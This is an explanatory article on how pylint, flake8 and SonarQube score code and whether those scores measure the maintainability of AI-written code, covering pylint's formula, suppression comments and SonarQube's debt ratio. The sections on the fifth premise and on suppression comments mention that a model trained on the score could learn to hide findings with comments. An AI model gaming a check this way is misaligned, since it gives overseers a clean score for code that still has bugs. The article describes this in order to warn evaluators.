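# Pylint, flake8 and SonarQube as Measures of the Quality of AI-Written Code

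## What static analysers check, and what maintainability means

Static analysis examines source code without running it. A linter is a static analysis tool that checks code against a list of rules on style, likely mistakes and structure. For each violation, it reports a finding that gives the rule and the location. Pylint and flake8 are linters for Python. SonarQube, a platform from SonarSource, does similar work for many languages. Pylint summarises its findings as a score of up to 10, flake8 as a count, and SonarQube as letter ratings from A to E, including one for maintainability.

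Programmers built Pylint, flake8 and SonarQube to check their own code. Researchers now also run them on code that large language models write and use the results to measure its quality, often its maintainability. Whether the results are a valid measure depends on what the tools check and what maintainability means.

### How a linter works

Take a two-line function:

```python
def area(width, height):
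    return width * height
```

A linter reads this function as plain text and splits it into tokens, the smallest meaningful units of the language, such as the keyword `def`, the name `area` and an opening bracket. Extra tokens mark the ends of lines and changes of indentation. A parser then builds an abstract syntax tree, which records how the parts nest. The top of the tree is a function definition, which contains two arguments and a body. The body holds one return statement, whose value is a multiplication of two names. The *ast* module in Python's standard library builds such trees. Pylint uses a separate library, astroid, which adds information that makes the tree easier to search.

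The syntax tree records code's structure but omits spacing and comments, so `width*height` and `width * height` parse to the same structure. A rule about spacing therefore has to work on lines or tokens, while a rule about unreachable code works on the tree. According to Flake8's *Receiving Information For A Check Plugin*, each check specifies whether it receives physical lines, logical lines (roughly, whole statements, which may span several physical lines) or the tree. Line checks run once per line and tree checks once per file. Pylint passes the raw text to its text rules, builds the tree, and then walks down it branch by branch, calling the relevant rules when it enters each node and again when it leaves.

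Pylint's *How to Write a Checker* works through a small rule of this sort, which reports a function that returns the same constant twice. Here is a function that breaks it:

```python
def fee(is_member):
    if is_member:
        return 5
    return 5
```

The rule starts an empty list when it enters `fee`. At the first `return` it adds the constant 5 to the list. At the second it finds 5 again and reports a finding at that line. It discards the list when it leaves the function, so returns in one function are never compared with those in another. The finding is useful here, since members and non-members pay the same fee and the `if` does nothing. But the rule would also fire on a validation function that deliberately returns `False` after each of several failed checks, because it compares constants without representing what the function is for. It also has an option that exempts whole numbers,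 so two projects with different settings can get different findings from the same file.

### Tests, type checkers and security scanners

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test might check that `area(3, 4)` returns 12. If the function added its arguments instead of multiplying them, the test would fail, but a linter would report nothing new because `width + height` is tidy Python.

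A type checker such as mypy also works without running the code, but it checks something narrower, namely whether the types of the values in a program fit together. If the programmer has declared both arguments of `area` to be whole numbers, a type checker reports the call `area(3, "4")` as an error. Python would run that call and return the text "444". Type checkers and linters overlap, since pylint also infers the types of some values to find mistakes.

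Security scanners use much the same methods as linters but apply different rules. Bandit, a scanner for Python, looks for calls and imports that are known to be risky. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) shows what both kinds of tool report about a function that counts the rows of a database table. Bandit reports that the code builds its database query by pasting text together, which may let an attacker insert commands. Pylint reports that the file has no opening description and that the variable name `e` breaks the naming convention. Blyth and colleagues call the naming finding debatable. SonarQube reports security findings alongside its other findings.

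### Four kinds of rule

The rules of a linter fall roughly into four kinds, though no tool sorts them in quite this way.

Layout rules concern spacing, indentation, blank lines and line length. Flake8 reports the missing spaces around the equals sign here:

```python
total=price
```

Naming and documentation rules concern what the author tells a human reader. Pylint reports that the next function's name should be in lower case with underscores, and that the function lacks a docstring, the short description that Python programmers put at the start of a function.

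```python
def CalcArea(width, height):
    return width * height
```

Rules about likely mistakes pick out code that is legal but probably wrong. A well-known Python case is a list as a default value:

```python
def add_item(item, basket=[]):
    basket.append(item)
    return basket
```

Python creates that default list once, when it defines the function, and every call that leaves out `basket` shares it. After `add_item("tea")`, calling `add_item("milk")` returns a basket holding both items, but a test that calls the function only once still passes.

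Structure rules concern the shape of the code: very long functions, deep nesting, too many branches or arguments, needless steps. Pylint reports an unnecessary `else` after a `return` in this function:

```python
def sign(number):
    if number > 0:
        return 1
    else:
        if number < 0:
            return -1
        else:
            return 0
```

Many structure rules check for code smells, which are features of working code that hint at a weakness in its design. An example is the same ten lines copied into three places. The program runs correctly, but a bug can appear later if someone edits two of the copies and forgets the third.

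Other structure rules are based on a count. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It equals one plus the number of branches in a function, which gives a count of the paths through it. `sign` has two branches, so its complexity is 3, with one path each for positive numbers, negative numbers and zero. Removing both `else` lines and the extra indentation would make the function easier to read but leave its complexity at 3, because the measure ignores nesting. In 2017 SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity, which gives extra weight to nesting.

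Pylint sorts its rules into its own categories, shown by the first letter of each rule's code. Blyth and colleagues count 55 convention rules, which cover layout, naming and documentation; 76 refactoring rules, which cover structure; 155 warnings for likely mistakes; 127 errors for definite mistakes; and nine informational rules.

### What maintainability means

The usual reference for the word is ISO/IEC 25010, a model of product quality from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The 2023 edition divides quality into nine characteristics, among them reliability, security and maintainability. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reproduces that edition unchanged. It defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the "intended maintainers" can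 modify a product, and divides it into five parts:

- Modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others.
- Reusability: the product, or a piece of it, can serve in more than one system.
- Analysability: maintainers can work out what a change would affect, why something failed, and which part to edit.
- Modifiability: maintainers can change the product without adding defects or making it worse.
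- Testability: people can design and carry out a fair test of whether the product meets a requirement.

In plain words, maintainability is how easily people can understand, change and extend a program without breaking it. Style and naming are not part of the definition. Because it refers to the intended maintainers, the same program could be maintainable for the team that knows it and much less so for another. A note to the definition allows maintainability to be read either as a capability inherent in the product or as the quality that maintainers experience while they work on it. A linter analyses only the code, so anything it measures is a property of the product.

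An annex to the standard distinguishes internal measures, which come from inspecting the code and other documents, from external measures, which come from testing the running system, and measures of quality in use, which come from watching people work with it. It lists automated analysis tools among the methods for internal measurement. According to the annex, internal measures can be used early in development to predict external ones. An internal measure used this way is a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is hard to measure, and it is only as useful as its connection to the quantity it replaces is strong.

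A January 2026 draft of the companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), includes both proxies and direct measures. For modularity it suggests the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity stays within a threshold, which each project or organisation chooses for itself. For reusability it suggests the share of modules that conform to the coding rules, and notes that the same measure can apply to analysability. For modifiability it compares how long changes took with how long people expected them to take. A change that was expected to take two hours but took three counts against the product, even if the code looks clean. The draft gives no ranges of values for good or bad grades because these depend on the kind of software and what its users need, whereas Pylint's score and SonarQube's letters come with a scale.

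Studies of AI-written code mostly measure maintainability by proxy, and they define it differently. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve such code, translates the standard's analysability and modifiability into naming, structure, complexity, code smells, idiomatic style and documentation. Blyth and colleagues count only pylint's refactoring findings as maintainability and put its convention findings under readability. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) counts both as maintainability, along with complexity and SonarQube's maintainability findings. A missing docstring is therefore a maintainability problem for Huang and colleagues but a readability problem for Blyth and colleagues.

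### Why evaluators of AI-written code took up these tools

The standard way to evaluate a code-writing model is to give it programming problems and run its answers against tests. The pass rate is the share of programs that pass. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, and MBPP are collections of short Python problems of this kind, and models now solve nearly all of them. In August 2025, Blyth and colleagues cited a score of 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, prompted without worked examples. They also cited a debugging method that raised OpenAI's GPT-4o from 90.2% to 98.2%.

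Top scores on harder tests are now also close to 100%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. Kadam reports that, as of 1 September 2026, the top model scored 97.00% and the third 96.20%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark on 23 February 2026, saying that it was "increasingly contaminated", which means that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI also audited a subset of the tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that rejected correct answers. Flawed tests may therefore account for some of the gap between the top score and 100%. The pass rate does little to distinguish the best models when their scores are within a point or two of one another.

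A pass rate would not measure readability even if scores were well below 100%. The nested version of `sign` above and a flat version return the same answer for every number, so no test of the output can distinguish them, although the difference matters to anyone who has to read the code. Similarly, a test that calls `sign(-2)` would still pass if someone renamed the argument `number` to `x` throughout the function.

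Static analysis gave evaluators an easy way to examine that remainder. Good tests take a lot of time and effort to write, but a linter needs none and applies the same rules to any file that parses. Huang and colleagues ran pylint, SonarQube and a third tool, Radon, over 65,663 Python programs from 73 models. Timing human maintainers as they modified that many programs would be infeasible. The tools were also familiar. Blyth and colleagues cite a survey in which 37% of developers said their projects enforce static analysis.

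### The argument from few findings to easy maintenance

If one model's code scores 9.1 and another's scores 8.4, concluding that the first model writes more maintainable code requires five linked premises.

1. The findings are real. Where the tool reports a broken rule, the code does break it, and the problem that the rule describes is present at that place.
2. The rules concern things that matter to maintainers. Code that breaks them takes longer to understand or to change, or goes wrong more often when someone changes it.
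3. The aggregate preserves the order of quality. A tool adds up findings of very different weight, from a missing space to a shared default list, and the total, score or letter still ranks the easier program above the harder one.
4. Numbers are comparable across programs and models. A given score means the same for a 20-line answer to a puzzle as for a large application, and the same for a model that writes tersely as for one that comments every line.
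5. The number keeps its meaning once someone optimises it. A program that scores well because its author, or a training process, aimed at the score is as maintainable as one that scores equally well without anyone having aimed at it.

Different uses depend on different links in this chain. A developer who reads the findings one by one and fixes those worth fixing needs them to be real and to concern something that matters, but can ignore the total. A team that tracks one project's score from month to month also needs the total to improve when the code does. Anyone who ranks models also needs the scores to be comparable across models. A company that rewards a model during training for a high score, or feeds findings back to it until the tool reports none, depends on all five links.

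## How pylint computes its score out of ten

Pylint adds up a program's findings, counting each error five times, and divides the total by the number of statements. It multiplies the result by ten and subtracts that from 10 to get the score. The score is therefore sensitive to a program's length and to how evaluators combine results from several programs, and both effects are largest for short answers to benchmark problems.

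### Six categories of finding

Each finding belongs to one of six categories, and the category alone determines its cost.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal (F) | Pylint could not finish its analysis | The user asks pylint to check a file that does not exist | Sets the score to 0 |
| Error (E) | Probable bug | `print("value: {}").format(123)`, which calls `format` on the result of `print` instead of on the text | 5 |
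| Warning (W) | Stylistic or minor programming problem | A file imports numpy and never uses it | 1 |
| Refactor (R) | Breach of a good-practice limit | A function has more than 12 branches | 1 |
| Convention (C) | Breach of the coding standard | A line ends in a space | 1 |
| Information (I) | Note about pylint's own run | A comment in the code turns off a rule | 0 |

Pylint reports code that breaks Python's grammar as an error. It reports a fatal finding when it cannot find a file or crashes while checking it, so the fault may lie with pylint. For example, the release notes for version 4.1.2 (Pylint, 2026) describe a fix for a crash on programs that called an attribute whose class pylint could not fully work out. Such programs can be legal Python, but the crash counted as a fatal finding and brought the score to 0.

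Informational findings have no effect on the score, as Pylint's guide to its output confirms, and most are off by default.

### The formula and the statement count

Pylint's *Standard Checkers* gives the default formula, which is equivalent to this:

```
max(0, 0 if fatal else 10 - 10 * (5 * error + warning + refactor + convention) / statement)
```

Each category name stands for the number of findings in that category, and `statement` is the number of statements pylint analysed. A score of 9.0 therefore means one convention finding for every ten statements, or one error for every fifty.

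A statement is a single instruction, such as an assignment, an import or a function definition. Astroid, the library that builds pylint's syntax tree, marks some kinds of node as statements, and pylint counts each marked node, including those nested inside other statements. The eight-line `sign` function above has six statements: the function definition, two `if` statements and three `return` statements. The `else` lines don't count separately because the tree stores each `else` as part of its `if`. Comments and blank lines don't count either, nor do docstrings, which astroid stores apart from the function's body. A forty-line dictionary created in a single assignment counts as one statement.

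Published pylint scores are hard to check because pylint by default prints the score without the statement count. Oxford RSE's *Linters*, a lesson for research programmers, shows a score of 8.00 for code with four findings, none of them errors. It gives the statement count as 31, but the formula would then return 8.71. With four such findings, a score of 8.00 requires 20 statements.

### How length and weights affect the score

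Each convention finding lowers the score by 10 points divided by the number of statements, and each error lowers it by five times as much. In a 50-statement program, a convention finding lowers the score by 0.2 points and an error by 1 point. In a 5-statement program, a convention finding lowers it by 2 points, and a single error brings it to 0.

Some findings occur at most once per file, so they lower the scores of short files far more. Pylint reports a missing description at the top of a file as one convention finding, regardless of the file's length. This finding lowers the score by 2 points in a 5-statement file and by 0.02 in a 500-statement file.

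Extra statements without findings raise the score. Here are two functions that square the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def squares(numbers):
    return [n * n for n in numbers if n > 0]
```

```python
def squares(numbers):
    result = []
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0:
            result.append(n * n)
    return result
```

If the short and long versions are each in their own file, and both lack a docstring and a file description, pylint reports the same two convention findings for each. The short version has two statements and scores 0, while the long version has six and scores 6.67. Many Python programmers would prefer the short version, and few would call it much harder to maintain. The scores differ only because pylint divides by the number of statements, so a model that writes compact code will score lower than one that writes out every step, even if both leave out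 the same docstrings.

The weights are also coarse. Adding a missing docstring to the `add_item` function above raises the score as much as fixing its shared default list. In a 20-statement program, either five missing docstrings or one undefined variable reduces the score to 7.5, although the undefined variable will crash the program when Python reaches that line.

Pylint multiplies errors by five, so probable bugs count for more than style. But in programs that already pass their tests, most of the obvious errors will be gone, so the score depends mainly on categories that all have the same weight.

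### The floor at zero

Pylint's maximum score has always been 10, but there was no minimum until version 2.13.0, released on 24 March 2022. That version added `max(0, ...)` and a term for fatal findings to the default formula (Pylint, *Full changelog*, 2022) and kept the same weights.

Pylint's newer formula has a floor of 0, so a 5-statement program scores 0 whether it has one error or ten. Without the floor, ten errors would give −90. The floor hides differences among the worst programs and can make improvements look smaller. *Install and use pylint for python 3*, a tutorial from the cloud-hosting company Linode, shows a small script rising from −5.00 to 4.00, which pylint reported as a gain of 9.00. Under the newer formula, the same edits would gain 4.00.

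The floor matters even more when someone averages the scores of many programs. If nine programs score 10 and a tenth has five errors in 5 statements, the tenth scores −40 under the old formula and the mean is 5.0. With the floor, it scores 0 and the mean is 9.0. Mean scores from studies that used the old formula are therefore not comparable with those from studies that used the new one.

The pylint version alone does not always show which formula a study used. According to Pylint's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a project whose configuration file comes from an earlier version has to replace the formula in that file to get the floor of zero. Users can also remove the floor deliberately.

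### Formulas, settings and versions

The `evaluation` option lets users replace this default formula with any Python expression that returns at most 10, and the expression can use the six category counts and the statement count. A team that cares only about probable bugs could use `10 - 10 * error / statement`. The constant `10` would also work, and would give full marks to every program with at least one statement. Pylint would still print "rated at 10.00/10", without indicating that the formula had changed.

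Settings also determine which problems pylint reports. By default, it flags functions with more than five arguments or fifty statements, and lines longer than 100 characters. Users can change these limits or turn the rules off. The developers leave some rules off by default because they produce too many false alarms or are matters of opinion.

The default rules also change between versions. Pylint (2023) announced that version 3.0 would no longer require names to have at least three characters. Before that, a function with arguments `a` and `b` received two convention findings, which lowered the score of a 5-statement program by 4 points. Since version 4.0, if a program assigns a new value to a top-level name written in capitals, Pylint treats the name as a variable and reports the capitals as a naming fault.

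Other changes remove false alarms. The notes for version 4.1.3, released on 11 October 2026, list 21 of these corrections. One fixes the handling of functions in popular libraries, including `torch.linalg.qr` in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Pylint had wrongly treated these functions as returning nothing, so it could report correct uses of their results as errors. Errors have a weight of 5, so one such mistake lowers the score of a 10-statement program by 5 points. Evaluators comparing two models therefore need to use the same pylint version and settings for both. Scores copied from older studies are poor baselines.

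### Mean score and pooled score

Benchmarks produce hundreds of separate programs. An evaluator can get a single score for them by running pylint on each program and averaging the scores, or by running it once on all the programs together. In a single run, pylint adds up the findings and statements across every file and applies the formula once to the totals.

The two methods can give very different answers. Take a 5-statement program with three convention findings and a 95-statement program with two:

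- The short program scores 10 − 10 × 3/5 = 4.0.
- The long program scores 10 − 10 × 2/95 = 9.79.
- The mean of the two scores is 6.89.
- Together the programs have 5 findings in 100 statements, so the pooled score is 9.5.

The mean weights each program equally, while the pooled score weights each statement equally, so long programs dominate it. The mean suits questions about the typical answer to a prompt, and the pooled score suits questions about the density of findings in everything the model wrote. Either is defensible, but the choice can change which of two models ranks higher, so a study has to state which it used.

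The pooled score equals the mean of the programs' scores weighted by statements, unless the floor of zero raises a program's score. Here the weighted mean is 0.05 × 4.0 + 0.95 × 9.79, which is also 9.5. If the short program had 20 convention findings instead of three, its own score would be 0 and the weighted mean would be 9.3, but the pooled score would be 7.8 because the pooled calculation counts all 20 findings.

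Running files together can also change the findings themselves. Pylint's duplicate-code rule looks for similar passages in different files, by default of four lines or more. If an evaluator runs pylint once over ten models' answers to the same problem, the rule may well flag the answers for resembling one another, which is not a fault in any of them. Running pylint separately on each answer avoids this. For a real project with many files, however, Pylint's developers recommend analysing all the code at once, because pylint infers the values that functions return and may miss some of them if it analyses only part of the project. They also warn that splitting the analysis across several processes can make the results vary from run to run.

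### Programs that do not parse

Pylint cannot build a syntax tree for a file with a syntax error, so it counts no statements there. If the run contains no other files, the formula would divide by zero, so pylint checks the statement count first and returns no score if the count is 0. According to a comment in the source code, this usually happens because of a syntax error. An empty file or a file with only comments also gets no score.

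According to the changelog for version 2.13.0, a fatal error gives a score of 0.0 even if the file has no statements. In more recent source code, though, pylint checks for statements before it applies the formula, so a run with a fatal error and no statements gets no score.

Evaluators who average scores have to decide how to treat programs without a score. Suppose models A and B each write 100 programs. Ninety of A's programs parse, with a mean score of 9.0, and all of B's parse, with a mean of 8.5. If the evaluator drops A's ten unscored programs, A leads by 9.0 to 8.5. If the evaluator counts them as 0, A's mean falls to 8.1 and B leads.

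A pooled run treats them differently again, because each syntax error adds 5 to the weighted total and nothing to the statement count. Suppose that A's 90 valid programs have 20 statements each and a pooled score of 9.0. Their weighted total is 180 over 1,800 statements. The ten syntax errors raise that total to 230, which lowers the score to 8.72. So A's result could be 9.0, 8.72 or 8.1, depending on a decision that may be missing from a results table.

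Dropping the failures also favours a model that fails mostly on difficult problems, since the average then covers mostly its answers to easier ones. Counting failures as 0 avoids this but combines the code's validity and its tidiness in one score. The clearest solution is to report separately the share of programs that parse, and to compare scores only on problems where both models wrote valid code.

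### Suppression comments

A suppression comment tells a tool to ignore a rule at a particular place. Here is a typical use in pylint:

```python
def on_click(button, event):  # pylint: disable=unused-argument
    print(button)
```

A GUI library might pass both arguments to every function of this kind, so the author has to accept `event` even though the function never uses it. Without the comment, pylint would report an unused argument. Pylint's *Messages control* explains how to apply such a comment to one line, the next line, a block or a whole function. A comment can name a single rule, a group of rules or a category. The comment `# pylint: skip-file` excludes the whole file.

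A comment that turns off a rule can raise a program's pylint score. When a rule fires, pylint first checks whether the rule is on at that line. If a comment has turned it off, pylint records the finding as ignored and stops before adding it to the totals, so the finding does not lower the score. The comment also leaves the number of statements unchanged. A 10-statement program with a single error scores 5.0. Adding a comment that suppresses the error raises the score to 10.0, although the bug is still there.

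The line `# pylint: disable=C,R,W,E` at the top of a file turns off every category that the formula subtracts points for, so almost any file that parses then scores 10. If the file is skipped instead, pylint never walks its syntax tree or counts its statements, so the file gets no score by itself and does not affect a pooled score.

Many suppressions are justified, since pylint raises false alarms. Evaluators can check for them by turning on `suppressed-message`, an informational finding that pylint reports each time a comment hides another finding. A related finding, `useless-suppression`, identifies comments that hide nothing. Both are off by default, so a standard run doesn't show whether a perfect score depends on suppressions. Checking is especially important if the score served as a training signal, because the training would also have rewarded the model for hiding findings.

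### What pylint's documentation claims

According to its home page, Pylint checks for errors, enforces a coding standard, looks for code smells and suggests ways to restructure code. Its developers caution that "Pylint isn't smarter than you" and may warn about things that a programmer did on purpose. For older projects, they advise starting with errors only and turning on convention and refactor findings gradually as priorities change. A team that follows this advice will see its score shift as it enables more rules, even if nobody edits the code.

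The guide to pylint's output calls the score a "global evaluation score" and explains how to hide it or replace its formula. Neither the guide, the home page nor the FAQ presents the score as a measure of maintainability or recommends it for comparing programs by different authors. Pylint does compare runs on the same code, printing the previous score and the change since then. Users can also set a minimum score, below which pylint exits with an error so that an automated check on a project fails.

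Pylint's developers and users disagreed about the score's value long before it was applied to AI-written code. In August 2015 Popa (2015), then a pylint maintainer, proposed on a mailing list that the project remove its summary reports, including the score. He thought they did little except "scaring new users" with numbers and negative scores. Skip Montanaro, a user, agreed. He had rarely found the reports useful, and then only as a sign of whether a project was improving or getting worse. He said some of his colleagues had relied on high scores as though pylint knew everything about Python, and he wanted beginners to concentrate on individual messages instead.

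Sylvain Thénault of Logilab, the French company where pylint began, argued for keeping the score. In his experience, it drew in newcomers, who wanted a higher number, and it worked as a rough automated check, such as requiring a project to score above 8. Popa agreed to keep it for newcomers. Pylint now hides its other reports by default but still prints the score.

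## How SonarQube turns findings into a maintainability rating

SonarQube's maintainability rating compares the estimated time needed to fix a program's maintainability findings with the estimated time it took to write the program. SonarQube gives the program an A if fixing would take at most 5% of the writing time, and an E if it would take 50% or more. Both estimates come from settings rather than measurements, and the defaults that SonarSource (now Sonar) chose strongly affect the rating.

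### Profiles, findings and modes

SonarQube checks code against a quality profile, the list of active rules for one language. According to Sonar's *Understanding quality profiles*, the built-in profiles are Sonar way core, extended and comprehensive, and core is the default. Core contains the same security rules as the other two, but only the reliability and maintainability rules that Sonar considers most important. A team can also build its own profile, turn rules on or off, and change a rule's severity or threshold.

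In a guide to these defaults, Sonar explains that it picks rules that suit nearly every project, cause little controversy, don't conflict with one another and rarely raise false alarms. Rules about style preferences tend not to meet these criteria.

The default profile also changes over time. Sonar removed ten rules from it in 2026 and announced the change in *Adjustments to the "Sonar way" quality profile*. The removed rules included a JavaScript rule against commented-out code and a Java rule that public static fields should be constant. A customer objected that breaking the Java rule can cause serious concurrency bugs. As with pylint, an upgrade can change the findings in unchanged code, so Sonar advises teams that need a stable set of rules to create their own profile.

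The administrator's choice between two modes then determines how each finding counts towards security, reliability or maintainability. In Standard Experience, every rule has one type (vulnerability, bug or code smell) and one severity. In Multi-Quality Rule mode, introduced in version 10.8, a rule can affect several qualities, with a separate severity for each. Sonar's *Changing instance modes* gives the example of a rule for Docker, a tool for packaging software, that requires the arguments of long commands to be sorted. Unsorted arguments are a minor code smell in Standard Experience, but in Multi-Quality Rule mode they are a medium problem for maintainability and a low one for reliability and security.

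### From repair times to the debt ratio

Every SonarQube rule has an estimated repair time, which applies to each finding from that rule. *How does Technical Debt being calculated*, an answer on Sonar's user forum, gives 1, 5 and 30 minutes as examples. Technical debt is the sum of these times over all maintainability findings. The total can differ between SonarQube's two modes because Standard Experience includes only code smells, while Multi-Quality Rule mode includes every finding that affects maintainability.

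SonarQube then divides the debt by the estimated time to write the code, which is 30 minutes a line by default:

```
technical debt ratio = technical debt / (30 minutes * lines of code)
```

A line of code is any physical line that contains something other than spaces and comments. Sonar's *Understanding measures and metrics* gives the example of a project with 122,563 minutes of debt and 63,987 lines. At 30 minutes per line, its estimated writing time is 63,987 × 30 = 1,919,610 minutes, so the ratio is 6.4%, which is a B. In eight-hour days, that is about 255 days of repairs on a project estimated to have taken about 4,000 days to write. To get an A, the team would have to clear about 55 days of debt.

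Pylint divides by statements, but SonarQube divides by lines, so layout affects its result. The two versions of `squares` above have two and six lines. If each has one finding with a repair time of five minutes, the short version has a ratio of 5/60, or 8.3%, and gets a B, while the long version has a ratio of 5/180, or 2.8%, and gets an A. Adding a forty-line dictionary, which pylint counts as one statement, lets a file have another hour of debt and still get an A.

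### What the rating grid allows

An A requires a ratio of at most 5%, and 5% of 30 minutes is 1.5 minutes. A file therefore keeps its A as long as it has no more than 1.5 minutes of debt per line. The same calculation gives limits for the other letters:

| Rating | Debt ratio | Debt per line | Debt in a 10-line function | Debt in a 1,000-line file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 5% | up to 1.5 minutes | up to 15 minutes | up to 25 hours |
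| B | under 10% | under 3 minutes | under 30 minutes | under 50 hours |
| C | under 20% | under 6 minutes | under 1 hour | under 100 hours |
| D | under 50% | under 15 minutes | under 2.5 hours | under 250 hours |
| E | 50% or more | 15 minutes or more | 2.5 hours or more | 250 hours or more |

In a 10-line function, a single finding can change the rating. Three five-minute findings leave the function with an A, a fourth lowers it to a B, and one 30-minute finding is enough for a C. In a 1,000-line file, the same 30-minute finding raises the ratio by 0.1 percentage points. That file could have 300 five-minute findings, nearly one for every three lines, and still get an A.

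In practice, most large projects get good ratings. On Sonar's forum, craig-landry, in *How to configure the maintainability rating?*, asked why a project with 171 open findings had an A. Sonar's tool had classed 56 of them as high severity, 99 as medium, 13 as low and 3 as informational. Even if all 171 findings concerned maintainability and took 10 minutes each to fix, the debt would be 1,710 minutes, and under the grid any project with at least 1,140 lines would get an A. Severity doesn't enter the formula, so a high-severity finding adds as much debt as a low-severity one that takes the same time to repair.

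The project's many empty files, which the user suspected of distorting the result, have no lines and so cannot affect the ratio. A Sonar employee named Colin said he had seen very few projects with anything other than an A or a B for their code as a whole, and thought that in a large enough project the estimated writing time far exceeds the debt. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because doubling both the lines and the findings leaves the ratio unchanged. The more basic reason is that 1.5 minutes a line is a generous allowance. Size matters mainly because a large project averages over many files, so its clean files offset the bad ones.

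craig-landry also thought that the calculation gave too much weight to code that nobody changes. Duplicated text in a file that has been untouched for two years worried him less than findings in important code that his team edits constantly. SonarQube adds the same repair time in both cases. Colin replied that how often code changes "isn't something we really surface in SonarQube", although Sonar's staff often discuss it.

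Sonar's *Code metrics* explains that administrators of the self-hosted versions can change both the development time assumed per line and the boundaries between letter ratings. Colin said that SonarQube Cloud, the hosted version, had no such option. If the project in the documentation's example used 15 minutes a line instead of 30, its ratio would double to 12.8% and its rating would fall from B to C.

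The cost per line is especially hard to interpret for AI-written code. At 30 minutes a line, a 10-line function takes five hours to write. That may be reasonable for a human team if it includes design, testing and debugging, but a language model produces the same function in seconds. With a single five-minute finding, the function would get an A at 30 minutes a line, but an E if the evaluator assumed one minute a line for AI-written code, mostly for review. The rating of the same code therefore depends on whether the evaluator has human or AI writing time in mind.

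### Reliability and security ratings

SonarQube also rates reliability and security from A to E, but each of these ratings depends only on the worst open finding of its kind. In Multi-Quality Rule mode, a project with no findings above the informational level gets an A. If the worst finding is of low severity, the project gets a B, medium a C, high a D, and blocker, the most severe level, an E. Standard Experience uses the same scheme with slightly different names for the severities.

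The number of findings and the length of the code don't directly affect the reliability rating, and repair times don't matter either. A project with one blocker bug in a million lines gets an E, while a project with 500 low-severity bugs in 1,000 lines gets a B. If the 56 high-severity findings in the forum case had all concerned reliability, the project would have had a D, no matter how much clean code it contained.

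A model that writes longer programs will tend to get worse ratings for reliability and security, because a longer program has more places for a severe finding to occur. Suppose that every 100 lines have a 1% chance of containing a high-severity bug, and that there are no blockers. A 100-line program then has a 1% chance of a D for reliability, and a 5,000-line program has a chance of about 40%, although the code is equally good. This handicap does not apply to the maintainability rating.

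The choice of mode also affects the reliability and security ratings. In Multi-Quality Rule mode, one list of unsorted Docker arguments is a low-severity finding for both reliability and security, so it lowers both ratings from A to B. In Standard Experience, it is only a code smell and leaves both at A. A study that reports SonarQube ratings without naming the mode omits a setting that can change them.

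### Cognitive complexity

Some maintainability findings come from measures of how hard a function is to follow. Cyclomatic complexity, described above, counts branches. Cognitive complexity also starts from breaks in the normal top-to-bottom order of the code, but adds more for breaks inside other breaks. The nested `sign` function shows how it works:

```python
def sign(number):
    if number > 0:        # +1
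        return 1
    else:                 # +1
        if number < 0:    # +2 (1 for the break, 1 for nesting)
            return -1
        else:             # +1
            return 0
```

The total is 5. The flat version drops both `else` lines:

```python
def sign(number):
    if number > 0:        # +1
        return 1
    if number < 0:        # +1
        return -1
    return 0
```

The flat version has a cognitive complexity of 2, while its cyclomatic complexity stays at 3. Its cognitive complexity is lower than the nested version's because a reader no longer has to remember being inside an `else` while reading the second condition.

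The gap between cyclomatic and cognitive complexity grows with deeper nesting. Campbell, in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, compares two Java methods that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. One uses a `switch` statement to turn a number into a word, and its cognitive complexity is 1 because a `switch` counts once however many cases it has. The other adds up prime numbers using a loop inside a loop, with a condition inside both and a jump out of the inner loop. Its cognitive complexity is 7, because the loops and the condition score 1, 2 and 3 as the nesting deepens and the jump adds 1. Campbell, who worked at SonarSource when the company introduced the measure, accepts that cyclomatic complexity is a good guide to how many tests a method needs, but not to how easy the method is to maintain.

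Campbell also expected programmers to try to improve any number SonarQube reported. The rules therefore ignore shorthand that condenses several lines readably, so that programmers don't have to write worse code to improve the number.

Cognitive complexity affects the maintainability rating only through a rule that sets a limit for each function. A function above the limit produces a finding, and the time needed to fix it adds to the technical debt. A function just below the limit adds nothing, even if it is hard to read. A team can change the limit in its quality profile.

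### SQALE and its assumptions about cost

The debt ratio comes from SQALE (Software Quality Assessment based on Lifecycle Expectations), a method by Letouzey that first appeared in 2010. *Managing Technical Debt with the SQALE Method* (Letouzey, 2016) starts from a list of practices that a team treats as its definition of "right code". Every breach of the list, and nothing else, creates debt. A tool estimates the cost of repairing each breach, adds up the costs and divides the total by the project's budget. Mallet, who co-founded Sonar and announced that its product would use the method, described the divisor in *SQALE, the ultimate Quality Model to assess Technical Debt* as the effort of redeveloping the application from scratch. SonarQube estimates that effort at 30 minutes a line.

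SQALE relies on a tool to estimate in advance how much work a repair will take. Letouzey calls the result a rough estimate and recommends that teams adjust the default values after seeing what those values produce. A default value cannot reflect how well a particular team knows the code or how many other files a repair would touch. Checking whether the values are accurate on average requires studies that time real repairs.

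The method also relies on the assumption that repair times can be added together. Mallet defends this by asking whether it makes sense to average several debts. But Letouzey acknowledges that repairs often depend on each other. If a function is so tangled that it needs a rewrite, time spent fixing its smaller findings first is wasted. By the same reasoning, the sum can overstate the work. For example, a function with one 30-minute finding for complexity and six five-minute findings for other things has an hour of debt, but half an hour of rewriting might remove all seven.

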